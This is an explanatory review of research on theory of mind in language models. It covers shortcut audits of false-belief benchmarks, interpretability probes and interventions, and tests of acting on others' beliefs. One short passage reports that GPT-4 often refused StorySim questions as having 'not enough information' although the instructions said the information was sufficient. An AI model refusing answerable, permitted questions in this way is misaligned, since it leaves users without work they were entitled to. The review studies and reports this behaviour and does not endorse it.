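The verdict on ToMi seems harsh. Questions about where the object really is, or where it was at the beginning, are control questions, like those about Sally's marble, and a model is supposed to be able to answer them without theory of mind. These rules show that ToMi's overall average is a poor measure, but they don't show how to answer its questions about beliefs. Le's group had already dealt with the problem with the average by requiring every answer about a story to be right.

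A test can also have a shortcut that a particular model doesn't use. GPT-4o scored over 10 percentage points lower than the rules on all four tests, so it could hardly have been following them. The audit shows only that a high score on these tests is not good evidence of tracking beliefs. Unlike a model's score, this conclusion won't go out of date when a better model appears.

The tests that passed were OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM. They also ask about things like intentions, goals and attitudes. Zhong and colleagues found these much harder to predict with simple rules than where somebody thinks an object is, which is what the Sally-Anne story tests and what the field has relied on heavily.

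### What models learn from a faulty test

Zhong and colleagues then compared what happened when they trained small Qwen models on a test that had failed the audit and on tests that had passed. They did not repair the faulty ones. One training method taught a model to produce the right answers directly. The other rewarded it for written reasoning that ended in a right answer. These are the larger model's scores:

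| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | Answers only | Rewarded reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM (failed) | ExploreToM | 62% | 96% | 94% |
| ExploreToM (failed) | Hi-ToM | 44% | 34% | 35% |
| OpenToM (passed) | OpenToM | 46% | 83% | 89% |
| OpenToM (passed) | ExploreToM | 62% | 64% | 71% |
| OpenToM (passed) | ToMATO | 68% | 57% | 70% |

Training on ExploreToM produced a nearly perfect score on that test but a worse score on Hi-ToM. It also made the model's reasoning less logically consistent, which other language models rated at 1 out of 10, down from 4.5. Training on OpenToM with rewarded reasoning improved scores on all three tests.

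ExploreToM and OpenToM differ in many ways besides shortcuts, so shortcuts may not fully explain the contrast. Hi-ToM and ExploreToM are also poor tests of whether an ability carries over, since both failed the audit. The ToMATO result is the most trustworthy, and the gain there was only three points.

Passing the audit doesn't guarantee that a test is free of shortcuts either. Zhong and colleagues reversed the right answers to OpenToM's questions by making small changes to its stories, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". The model trained on answers alone fell from 83 per cent to 66, while the one rewarded for reasoning fell from 89 to 81. Both had presumably learned cues that the audit missed, or that were too weak to make the test fail it. Auditing tests and altering their stories therefore work best together.

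### Tests built to avoid these faults

FANToM, which Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues released in 2023, replaced the Sally-Anne plot with conversations about subjects such as pets. Some of the people miss part of the conversation, so they lack information that the others have. The model must answer several kinds of question about what each person knows. Chen and colleagues say the aim is to detect "illusory" theory of mind, where a model answers one question correctly but misses another that requires the same reasoning.

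The strictest score requires every answer in a set to be right. In the figures that de Haan and colleagues reprint, GPT-4o did this for 11 per cent of sets, DeepSeek R1 for 38 per cent and o1-preview for 44 per cent. This scoring makes shortcuts less useful. A rule that answers about 85 per cent of single questions correctly would get six in a row right only 38 per cent of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

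FANToM's factual questions are meant to show whether a model has followed the conversation, but one of the giveaways Zhong and colleagues found was in these questions. When there were two options and one stated that the text "does not provide" the information, the other was always right. A model could pass this control without reading the conversation, and its failures on the belief questions would then look like a specific weakness in theory of mind.

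ExploreToM, by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, tackles contamination by generating stories that no model has seen. A program works out the events, and a language model writes them up. But the audit shows that the answers can still be easy to predict. In many of the stories, only one room could be the answer, much as BORIS inferred adultery because only one activity on its bedroom list involved two people. For questions about containers, naming the last container mentioned is right 72 per cent of the time, so most of these questions can be answered by keeping track of the object and ignoring the characters.

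Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, wanted more control over the stories. Their program, StorySim, starts from a *storyboard*, which sets the characters, the map of rooms, the number of events and a few events that must happen at particular times. StorySim fills in the rest at random and turns each event into a plain sentence. In a typical story, eight people wander between six rooms for 100 events. When someone leaves a room, anyone still in it can see where that person goes next.

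In a first-order question, Bob and Alice meet in a room, and Alice leaves for a second room. Later, while Bob is elsewhere, she moves to a third. The model has to say where Bob thinks Alice is. Twelve students answered 50 questions each and averaged 96 per cent, so people can do this, though it is tedious.

GPT-4 and R1 both scored 100 per cent on stories that followed the Sally-Anne plot exactly. On random stories of the same length, only five events, GPT-4 scored 75 per cent and R1 scored 87 per cent. Length can't explain the drop, which suggests that the familiar plot had been helping them.

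On longer stories, GPT-4 often refused to answer because there was "not enough information", although the instructions said there was. These refusals may reflect caution more than a failure to track beliefs, as with its answers about Lisa and the new curtains. GPT-4 also tended to wrongly name the first room where the two characters had met, which looks more like a shortcut. Getachew and Saparov had expected models to name Alice's latest location instead, but found no general tendency to do so.

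In StorySim's published settings for first-order questions, Bob and Alice always meet at step 10 and Alice always leaves at step 11, so answering with the place she goes at step 11 would be right every time. A model seeing these stories for the first time has no way to discover this pattern, but anyone who used them for training would have to vary the timing, or the model could learn to answer by counting steps.

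StorySim's best feature is its matched belief and factual questions. In the second-order version, Bob, Charlie and Alice meet before Alice moves on, and the model has to say where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. A factual question about the same events, with the same answer, asks where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the room with her. If a model gets only the factual question right, it can follow a 100-event story, so its mistake on the belief question must come from what that question adds.

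Most models did better on the factual question than on the one about beliefs, though GPT-4 and R1 were among the exceptions. In a version of the paper from April 2026, the newer GPT-5.4 showed the same gap, doing extremely well on the factual question but struggling with the belief question. The same model did very well on CoMMET's belief stories.

The factual question is easier in one respect, because it specifies which meeting to look for. To answer the belief question, a model has to realise that this meeting determines what Bob thinks Charlie believes, and that Charlie's later meeting with Alice does not, because Bob missed it. GPT-5.4 could find the right meeting when the question specified it, but often failed to recognise on its own that this meeting mattered.

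## Evidence from inside language models

A sceptic could read BORIS's four knowledge rules and see that none covered false beliefs. A language model has billions of numbers instead of rules, so researchers have to experiment on its internal activity. They can do this only with models whose developers have released those numbers, which excludes the strongest models.

### Reading a belief with a probe

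A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. Components called *attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to extract a piece of information from these numbers.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes on Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training sets). In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. After the story came a statement about what was in the pitcher. One set of probes had to tell whether the statement was true in fact, and another whether it was true as far as Noor knew:

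| | "Almond milk" | "Oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | True in fact, true for Noor | False in fact, false for Noor |
| Noor doesn't see it | True in fact, false for Noor | False in fact, true for Noor |

If **x** is the list of numbers from one head at the last token, the probe computes

*p* = *σ*(**w** · **x** + *b*)

where **w** gives each number a weight, *b* is a constant, and *σ* turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

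The probe could predict from the activity of many heads whether the statement was actually true. When it had to predict whether Noor believed the statement, it did no better than chance on most heads, but was over 80 per cent accurate on a group in the middle layers. No single word cue could explain this accuracy, because neither "doesn't see" nor "almond" predicts the answer without the other. The probe only adds up weighted numbers, so the activity it uses must already combine the two facts.

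But a network that mixes its inputs in so many ways will contain many combinations that don't affect what it writes. This one seems to have had little effect on Mistral's answers. When Zhu and colleagues asked it directly what characters like Noor believed, it got only 33 per cent of the two-option false-belief questions right.

### Changing the activity

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change the activity that carries it and see whether the answer changes as predicted. This is an *intervention*. Zhu and colleagues took the direction in which activity shifts when a statement is true for the character but false in fact, and pushed the most informative heads that way while the model answered. They also tried random directions, and repeated the experiment on a DeepSeek model of the same size. These are the percentages of right answers:

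| | True belief | False belief | Both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unchanged | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random push | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, belief push | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, unchanged | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, random push | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek, belief push | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The push doubled Mistral's score on false beliefs. The last column, which shows how often a model got both versions of a story right, is more informative, because a push that only made the model call every character mistaken would raise its score on one version and lower it on the other. Mistral got both versions right far more often than before, so the push did more than create that bias. DeepSeek showed no such improvement, so its gain on false beliefs may be little more than a new bias toward calling characters mistaken.

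These results show that the activity can affect answers about beliefs. They don't show how a model gets from the story to the answer.

### How Llama finds Bob's beer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, proposed a full sequence of steps and tested each one, mainly in the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's model Llama 3. One of their stories goes like this:

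Bob and Carla are working in a busy restaurant. Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer. Then Carla grabs an opaque cup and fills it with coffee.

The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model finds the answer as follows:

1. It marks each item by its order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink.
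2. It copies the marks for Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", where they serve as an address.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it copies the same two marks to the last token, where they serve as a pointer.
4. Attention heads match the pointer to the address and bring back the mark "first drink".
5. Later heads use that mark to find the word "beer".

Steps 4 and 5 are *lookbacks*, in which the model retrieves something it stored earlier in the text.

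The best test of this account uses two stories. In the first, the one above, the question is about Carla and the cup, so the answer is coffee, the second drink. In the other, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is tea, the first drink. The researchers ran the model on the first story but replaced its activity at the last token with activity from the other:

| Where they replaced the activity | Answer to the first story |
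|---|---|
| A layer between 34 and 52 | Beer |
| A layer after 56 | Tea |

The model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories when the replacement came after layer 56, so by then the activity carried the word itself. When the replacement came in the middle layers, the model consistently answered "beer", which is more revealing because it is wrong for both stories. If those layers had carried the word "tea", the model would have answered "tea". "Beer" makes sense if they carried only "first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was reading.

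In another experiment, the researchers tested the copying by swapping the marks on the characters and objects. If the model copies those marks to both the address and the pointer, the two should still match and the answer should stay the same. But if the researchers hold the drink tokens fixed, so that only the pointer changes, the model should name the other drink. Both predictions held, the second when the researchers made the swap between layers 20 and 34.

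So far the model has only had to work out who did what. "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" has the same answer as "What did Bob put in the bottle?", so a program could answer both from one record. To test whether the model can track what each character knows about the others' actions, some stories add two sentences, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" and "Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." With these added, Bob also knows what is in the cup.

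When the researchers copied the model's activity from a story in which Bob could observe Carla into one in which he couldn't, the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Replacing the activity at the sentence about observing changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and replacing it at the question did so after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when they replaced both. This suggests another lookback, from the question to the sentence about who can see whom. Prakash and colleagues think it retrieves the order mark of the person being watched, but they couldn't confirm this using stories with only two characters.

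The interventions provide much stronger evidence than correct answers could, but the task is narrow. Each container in the restaurant stories is filled only once, so a character may not know what is in it but never has a false belief about it. The model also received instructions that characters form beliefs only by doing something or observing it, and the stories specified who could observe whom. The model therefore never had to infer what a character knows from the fact that a container is transparent, which is the inference GPT-4 got wrong.

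The researchers also chose models that could already do the task, and stories that those models answered correctly. They found the same steps in Qwen2.5-14B and in a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. When a story had three characters, all three models could still answer if no character observed another, but none could answer reliably if one did. In BigToM, the set of stories that includes Noor's, some characters really are mistaken. Llama's activity followed a similar pattern on these stories, but the researchers could repeat only some of the experiments, and the model encoded the information in different directions than it had for the restaurant stories.

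### Damaging a few parameters

Researchers can also change a model's parameters instead of its activity. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the parameters that most affected answers to false-belief tasks. They excluded those that also mattered most for predicting ordinary text, and replaced the remaining ones they had found with an average value. Most of the models they tested had one to eight billion parameters, and two were small reasoning models from DeepSeek. In each model, they changed at most 0.005 per cent of the parameters in the matrices they targeted.

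The average score of Llama-3-8B on Kosinski's tasks fell from 62 to 49 per cent, and the two reasoning models lost six and eight points. Altering random parameters had no such effect. But the same damage also made models worse at repeating a passage and at a general knowledge test, so the lower scores don't establish that theory of mind depends on a tiny part of the model. Wu and colleagues traced the declines to the way the models encode the positions of words. A model that encodes word order poorly will do badly on stories about who moved what, and on many other tasks. The reported drops were probably also larger than typical, because the researchers tried about 25 amounts of damage for each model and reported the one that lowered the theory-of-mind score most.

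The separate scores give further reason to doubt that the average measures belief tracking. After the damage, the instruction-trained version of Llama-3-8B improved from 87.5 to 96 per cent on false beliefs about mislabelled containers. But when the character had looked inside the container and so knew the label was wrong, the model's score fell from 41 to 17 per cent. We would expect this pattern from a model that had come to rely more on the label.

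In a news release from Stevens Institute of Technology, one of the two researchers who work there says that models use patterns for tracking words to form internal "beliefs". The experiments are much stronger evidence that models track words than that they form beliefs.

### Belief heads, photographs and Python

A label can also mislead when switching off a component has a much more selective effect. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a system of AI agents that designs and runs experiments on other models. In Pythia-1B, a small research model, the system identified an "attributed-belief" head and several "personal-belief" heads. In a typical question, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. Switching off the attributed-belief head reduced accuracy on what the person believes from 86 to 34 per cent, while accuracy on what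 is really true stayed at 71 per cent. The model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed.

That head clearly matters for the question about James, but it may simply help the model copy "Los Angeles" from the prompt, which states his belief outright. Switching off the personal-belief heads lowered accuracy on the real location from 78 to 21 per cent and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100. This is consistent with the model copying the prompt instead of recalling facts from training. A good check would be to replace James with a leaflet that gives the wrong city and ask the model what is printed on it. If the same head matters just as much for that question, "attributed belief" is the wrong name for it.

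Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, ran a check of this kind on false-belief stories, using Qwen2.5-14B and, for some of the experiments, Gemma-2-27B. They compared three tasks:

- **Belief:** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
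- **Photograph:** Somebody photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show it?
- **Code:** In the programming language Python, `b = a.copy()` gives *b* its own copy of a list, which stays the same when *a* changes. With `b = a`, both names refer to one list, so *b* changes too. What is in *b* after a change to *a*?

Each task has one version in which the belief, picture or copy is out of date and one in which it is current. The researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time and measured how the answer shifted. In Qwen, heads in layers 29 to 35 mattered most when a belief went out of date, and other heads, mostly in later layers, retrieved the answer. Largely the same middle-layer heads mattered for all three tasks. Across all 1,920 heads, the effects for belief and code correlated at 0.87.

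Sahin and colleagues then measured the direction in which the middle-layer heads' activity shifted in each task, and pushed the heads that way during the other tasks. The table gives the effect on the model's answer as a percentage of the effect of the task's own direction:

| Questions about | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Code direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100 | 111 | 75 |
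| Photographs | 68 | 100 | 23 |
| Code | 36 | 39 | 100 |

A direction taken from photographs changed answers about Alice slightly more than the direction taken from beliefs did. A researcher who had tested only the stories about beliefs could reasonably have called these "false-belief heads". That would have been the mistake McDermott warned about when he objected to naming a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". "Out-of-date heads" would be a better name, though it might need to change if someone finds another task that uses them.

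Even that name is open to question, because in the stories about beliefs and photographs the out-of-date answer is always the first place mentioned. Heads that signalled "use the first place", the oldest shortcut for the Sally-Anne story, would have looked the same. In the code task, the researchers could vary the answer's position separately. The heads' activity closely matched whether *b* was a separate copy, and matched the answer's position much less closely. This makes the shortcut a less likely explanation, though the check covered only code.

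The result counts against the idea that Qwen passes these tests only by recalling the Sally and Anne story, since Python lists don't involve that story. It also differs from the usual finding in people, whose brains have a region that responds more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs, although some researchers dispute how to interpret this. The result does not show that Qwen lacks theory of mind, because noticing that somebody's information is out of date is a large part of what the false-belief test requires, and a model has no obvious need for separate machinery to do it.

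But theory of mind requires more than a signal that some belief is out of date. If Alice and Bob had each last seen the truck in a different place, that signal would not indicate where each would look. The stories in this study followed three templates, with one relevant belief and two possible answers, so they could not test this. The study also leaves open whether Qwen has other machinery that is specific to beliefs.

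In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) report a different kind of overlap, between theory of mind and working out what a speaker means. They interpret this as evidence that models integrate the two abilities. Shared machinery for social reasoning would explain the overlap, but so would machinery that also handles photographs and code. Non-social controls help distinguish these explanations.

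Internal experiments can therefore rule out some explanations that right answers alone can't. For example, a word cue is very hard to square with the "beer" result. But the experiments depend on which comparisons the researchers choose, and they can't show that a list of components is complete. The studies above also leave out the most capable models. The only reasoning models whose internals they examined were Wu and colleagues' two small DeepSeek models, and newer models may well work differently.

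### An outside record of beliefs

Another way to know how a system keeps track of beliefs is to write that part by hand. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, did this with SymbolicToM, a program that keeps a record of each character's beliefs outside the language model. In their example, Alice puts celery in a basket and leaves the room, and Bob moves it to a box. The program works through the story one sentence at a time:

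1. It updates a graph of the true situation, in which links connect the celery to its container and so on. It uses language models to work out what each sentence changes.
2. It finds the witnesses, who are the characters connected to the change in the graph. Bob is in the room, so he is a witness, but Alice is not.
3. It updates the graphs of what each witness believes, and of what each witness thinks the other witnesses believe.

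To answer where Bob thinks Alice will look, the program selects the graph of what Bob thinks Alice believes. It then gives the language model only the sentences in that graph and the question "Where is the celery?", so the model never has to answer a question about beliefs. This resembles TALE-SPIN's method of labelling each fact with the characters who believe it, except that the language model reads the story, which TALE-SPIN could not do.

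With this help, GPT-3's accuracy on the false-belief test ToMi rose by 38 percentage points, to 92 per cent. The gain suggested that GPT-3 could track where objects were but not keep separate accounts of what different people knew. Sclar and colleagues also argued that making models larger would not give them theory of mind.

Because the record is explicit, a reader can also find its faults without running the program. When a character enters a room, SymbolicToM adds everything connected to that room to the character's beliefs. Applying this rule by hand to the Sally-Anne story would add "the marble is in the box" to Sally's beliefs as soon as she returned, before she opened anything.

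A close reading of ToMi's stories also revealed a fault in the test. In one template, Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver then moves an object out of a basket. In the answer key, Ethan always thinks the object is still in the basket. In a small study, 80 per cent of people agreed when Oliver moved a hat to a box, but only 20 per cent did when he moved an apple to the pantry. A pantry is usually in or near a kitchen, so those who disagreed presumably assumed that Ethan would see the apple arrive. Sclar and colleagues added sentences stating where each container was.

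Later models don't need an outside record for short stories like these, as their scores on newer tests show. Training has also helped small models more than some forms of outside guidance. Zhong and colleagues raised a Qwen model's score on OpenToM from 46 to 89 per cent by rewarding its reasoning. Two methods that guide the untrained model step by step raised it only to 50 and 57 per cent. The comparison gives training an advantage, because the trained model had practised on the same kind of question, but the difference is still large.

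This doesn't quite refute the argument about size, since newer models also differ from GPT-3 in their training. Reasoning models now often write out who was present at each event before they answer, which is a rough belief record. A record kept outside the model might still help with StorySim's hundred-event stories, where GPT-5.4 did poorly on the belief questions. The sentences in those stories are so predictable that a program could keep the record with very little help from a language model.

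## Tests of acting on another's beliefs

Nearly all the tests described so far end with a question, such as where Sally will look for her marble. People also use the answers to such questions to decide what to do. Someone who wants to help Sally will tell her that Anne has moved the marble, while someone who wants to keep the marble will say nothing and let her look in the basket. A test of acting on beliefs gives the model a goal and checks whether its actions fit what somebody else knows.

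Most story-understanding programs could not have taken such a test, because they only answered questions and wrote summaries. TALE-SPIN's characters planned around what they thought of one another, but only in a world the program made up.

### Predicting rock without playing paper

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position* that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are "broken" because they measure only *literal theory of mind*, the ability to predict others' actions or beliefs. They don't measure *functional theory of mind*, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to a particular partner. Psychologists can usually test people for literal theory of mind and assume the functional kind, since a person who expects an opponent to play rock will normally play paper. Riemer and colleagues objected to making the same assumption about language models.

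They had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured functional theory of mind by *regret*, the reward a player misses by not playing as well as possible:

regret = Σ (best possible reward in round *t* − actual reward in round *t*)

Regret per round is 0 for a player that always wins and averages 1 for a player that chooses at random. The last column below shows what each player's regret would have been if it had always chosen the winning reply to its own prediction.

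| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled 32B | 64% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 predicted the opponent's move almost perfectly but played hardly better than chance. With a different style of prompt that phrased the choice of move as a question, showing Mixtral its own prediction beforehand lowered its regret from 0.88 to 0.64, but following the prediction would have lowered it much further. The small DeepSeek reasoning model played very well but predicted badly, so a test of its predictions would have underrated it. These models are old, but the results still show that prediction and play have to be measured separately.

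It is less clear that the game measures theory of mind. The simple learning program kept a table of which moves had worked and had no representation of an opponent's beliefs, yet it played nearly perfectly. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define theory of mind by what it achieves and do not require a model of anyone's mind. Their definition is sensible for someone choosing an AI system to work with people, but a program can meet it through habit.

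Another of their experiments suggests that Llama 3 relied heavily on habit. When they told Llama 3 70B the opponent's next move, it still had a regret of 0.24 per round, or 0.15 if they also stressed that it should maximise its reward. When they then removed the record of earlier rounds, its regret rose to 1.28, worse than random play. Since it still had the opponent's move and the payoffs, it didn't fail by mispredicting the opponent. With the record, it had probably been repeating whatever had won before.

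An opponent that bases its moves on the player's is harder to beat by habit. Against one that did this in the style of tit-for-tat, the DeepSeek model's regret rose from 0.07 to 0.91, while the learning program's rose only to 0.22. But the DeepSeek model did much better than the program with such a partner in a cooperative game, so it did not have a general problem with partners who respond.

### Mary's mouldy Pringles

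In October 2024, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, reported a similar gap in how models answer questions about stories. In one of their 1,147 stories, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer three questions, each with two options:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
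- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2 | 23.6 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0 | 40.6 | 22.3 |

Larger models scored above 95 per cent on the first question but at least 30 per cent lower on the second. These models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, in a later version of the paper, GPT-5. The reasoning model o1-preview did best on the second question, with 84.1 per cent.

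Claude 3 Haiku scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it must usually have predicted that Mary would report mould she could not see. Three-year-olds make the same mistake in the false-belief test.

The high scores on the first question are weaker evidence than they look. In every SimpleToM story the character is unaware of the problem, so a model that always answered "no" would get 100 per cent. Llama 2 had this habit in the test on tactless remarks. Part of the gap may therefore come from habitual answers that happen to be right for the first question and wrong for the second. A second version of each story, in which the character discovers the problem in time (for example, Mary opens the can before she reaches the cashier), would show how much the models' answers depend on what the character has seen.

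*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports attempts to close the gap in smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what the character knew 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted the character's behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time. A reminder about the character's mental state raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour to 63.2 per cent, so much of the trouble was that Llama did not use the belief unprompted. Showing it an answered question from a similar story raised that accuracy to 66.0 per cent, but its score on judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2 to 14.0, so it had not simply become better at using beliefs.

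By Riemer's definition, all three of Gu's questions test literal theory of mind, because the model only predicts or judges what Mary does. A test of functional theory of mind requires the model itself to act.

### The tailor and the surgeon

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) uses a one-move game to test whether a model can act on another's beliefs. Two copies of a model each choose a word from the same list without communicating, and they win only if they choose the same word. The players need a *Schelling point*, an option that stands out to both of them.

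In one scenario, the prompt tells one copy that it is a tailor and the other that it is a surgeon. The words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", in random order. Suppose the tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon doesn't know who the tailor is. Both players also know who knows what. They should reason as follows:

1. The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so "fabric" is a poor choice, and nothing points to "stitches" as a word that the two trades share.
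2. The surgeon knows that the other player has been told about the surgeon's job, and so expects that player to choose the most surgical word, "scalpel".
3. The tailor realises that the surgeon can't take tailoring into account, and chooses "scalpel" too.

The best feature of the test is that the words, the jobs and the goal stay the same while the players' knowledge changes:

| Who knows the other's job | Expected word | Reason |
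|---|---|---|
| Both | Stitches | It suits both jobs |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel | Surgery is the only job both players know about |
| Neither | Bicycle | It has nothing to do with either job |

A model that always looked for the word with the most connections would choose "stitches" every time and be right in only one row.

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten such scenarios, with three styles of prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model among them, chose the expected word nearly every time, both when the two players knew each other's jobs and when only one knew the other's. When only one knew, most of the other models succeeded in 20 to 30 per cent of games, which is poor but better than the 6 per cent or so expected from two players choosing at random. The errors came mostly from the better-informed player, who chose "fabric" or "stitches" as if the surgeon knew the other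 player was a tailor.

When neither player knew the other's job, most models succeeded in 10 to 30 per cent of games if instructed to think about what the other player knew, and almost never otherwise. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble without that instruction. Usually at least one player chose the word for its own job, which the other player had no reason to choose.

Rocca and colleagues suggest that good scores on older tests may come partly from matching familiar plots. Winnie Street, one of the paper's senior authors, had found in a 2024 study that GPT-4 was about as good as adults at following nested beliefs.

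The result for players who know nothing about each other is the least convincing, because "bicycle" is not obviously the right answer. "Stitches" is connected to two of the other words, so a player who ignored both jobs might reasonably choose it. If both players chose it, they would win the game but not be counted as choosing the expected word. Rocca and colleagues did not test people, so we don't know how often two humans would choose "bicycle".

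Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have helped it because a word that stands out to the model writing a scenario will probably stand out to two more copies of that model. Its lead is too large for this advantage to explain easily, but a fairer test would pair each model with a different model and use words that people had chosen. Two of the ten scenarios are also nearly identical, with a tailor, a surgeon and almost the same words.

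In many of the lost games, the models described both players' knowledge correctly in their written reasoning but still failed to match, though here too Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge.

### A picture frame in the wrong place

Longer tasks require a model to keep acting on what its partners know as that knowledge changes. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks, each placing two to four model-controlled agents in a simulated house. The agents see different things, can't enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages.

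In one task, Agent 0 knows that a picture frame belongs on cabinet 43 in the kitchen, but can't enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows that the frame is in a closet it can't enter. Agent 2 can carry the frame, but doesn't know where it should go. This is what happened:

1. For four turns, Agent 0 searches the house and sends no message.
2. On turn 5, Agent 1 guesses and asks Agent 2 to put the frame on cabinet 40.
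3. On turn 10, Agent 2 does so.
4. On turn 16, Agent 0 finally tells Agent 2 about cabinet 43. By then it is too late to move the frame.

Juneja and colleagues conclude that Agent 0 did not foresee that Agent 1 would guess. They classed 37 of the 40 failures they examined as breakdowns of this general kind, in which agents mishandled who knew what. But Agent 0 may have known that the others lacked the information and put off telling them, which would be a failure of planning. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot test based on failures in teams of AI agents, similarly allows for mistakes that come from the system's design or tools and involve no belief about a partner.

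After each run, the researchers also asked the agents what their partners knew. The headline result is that on the hard set of tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, while they answered 45 per cent of the questions correctly on average. Those are different measures, and the average rate of completing a task was about 5 per cent. That is still a very large gap, but it disappears on the standard set. These are the average scores, in per cent, for the four models with complete results:

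| Model | Standard: task completed | Standard: questions right | Hard: task completed | Hard: questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

On the standard set, both Gemini models were better at acting than at answering. The way the researchers built the hard set probably explains much of the difference between the two sets' results. An AI agent wrote the tasks using earlier ones as examples. For the hard set, 90 per cent of those examples were tasks that models had failed to complete, compared with 80 per cent for the standard set. Selecting for tasks that models fail to complete will tend to produce a gap between how well they act and how well they answer. The hard set shows that current models can fail badly at sharing information, but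 not how often they would do so on tasks chosen in some other way.

The questions also come too late for their answers to explain the failures. Agent 0 had already sent its message by the end of the run with the picture frame, so a correct answer about what Agent 2 knew would not show what Agent 0 had worked out on turn 4.

### Bringing about a belief

A model can also act to change what someone believes. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) reversed the false-belief test. It gave models a goal, such as making one character believe that an object was in a room it had left, which they had to achieve by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 per cent of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, although its performance varied more than theirs across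 settings.

### What success and failure can mean

It is harder to pass these tests by remembering a story. Agent 0's best move on turn 4 depends on what its partners have done in the first three turns, and no textbook prints the answer. But Llama 3 improved at rock, paper, scissors when it could see which moves had won, and a model could do well in Slater's test by searching through sequences of moves, as it would in a puzzle about blocks. Failure is no easier to interpret, since a model may understand its partner and plan badly. Different control conditions deal with these possibilities:

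| Possible explanation | Control | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows a habit | Change only who knows what | The tailor and the surgeon |
| The task is too hard even without hidden information | Give every agent all the information | EnactToM |
| The model doesn't work out the belief, or doesn't bring it to mind | State the belief, or the partner's next move | Rock, paper, scissors; Saxena's reminder |
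| The model has trouble acting, though it can answer | Ask about the same beliefs in a matched question | Slater's test |
| The model plans well but does not track minds | Replace the partner with an object that carries outdated information | None of these studies |

EnactToM's control is essential because, without it, 51 per cent of the generated tasks were impossible for the agents even with full information. But the control also removes the need to decide what to tell whom, so it can't separate misjudging a partner's knowledge from using messages badly. Telling an agent what its partner believes separates the two better. If a note on turn 1 had told Agent 0 that nobody else knew about cabinet 43, and it had still waited until turn 16, its problem would have been with planning.

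On Slater's 440 tasks involving false beliefs, GPT-5 succeeded by acting 80 per cent of the time and answered all the matched questions correctly 77 per cent of the time. These successes were often on different tasks, as it passed 74 only by acting and 62 only by answering. If both versions measured the same ability and acting only added difficulty, GPT-5 should have passed few tasks only by acting. Slater and colleagues could not explain the pattern, but they suggest that training models to act as agents may make the acting version easier for them.

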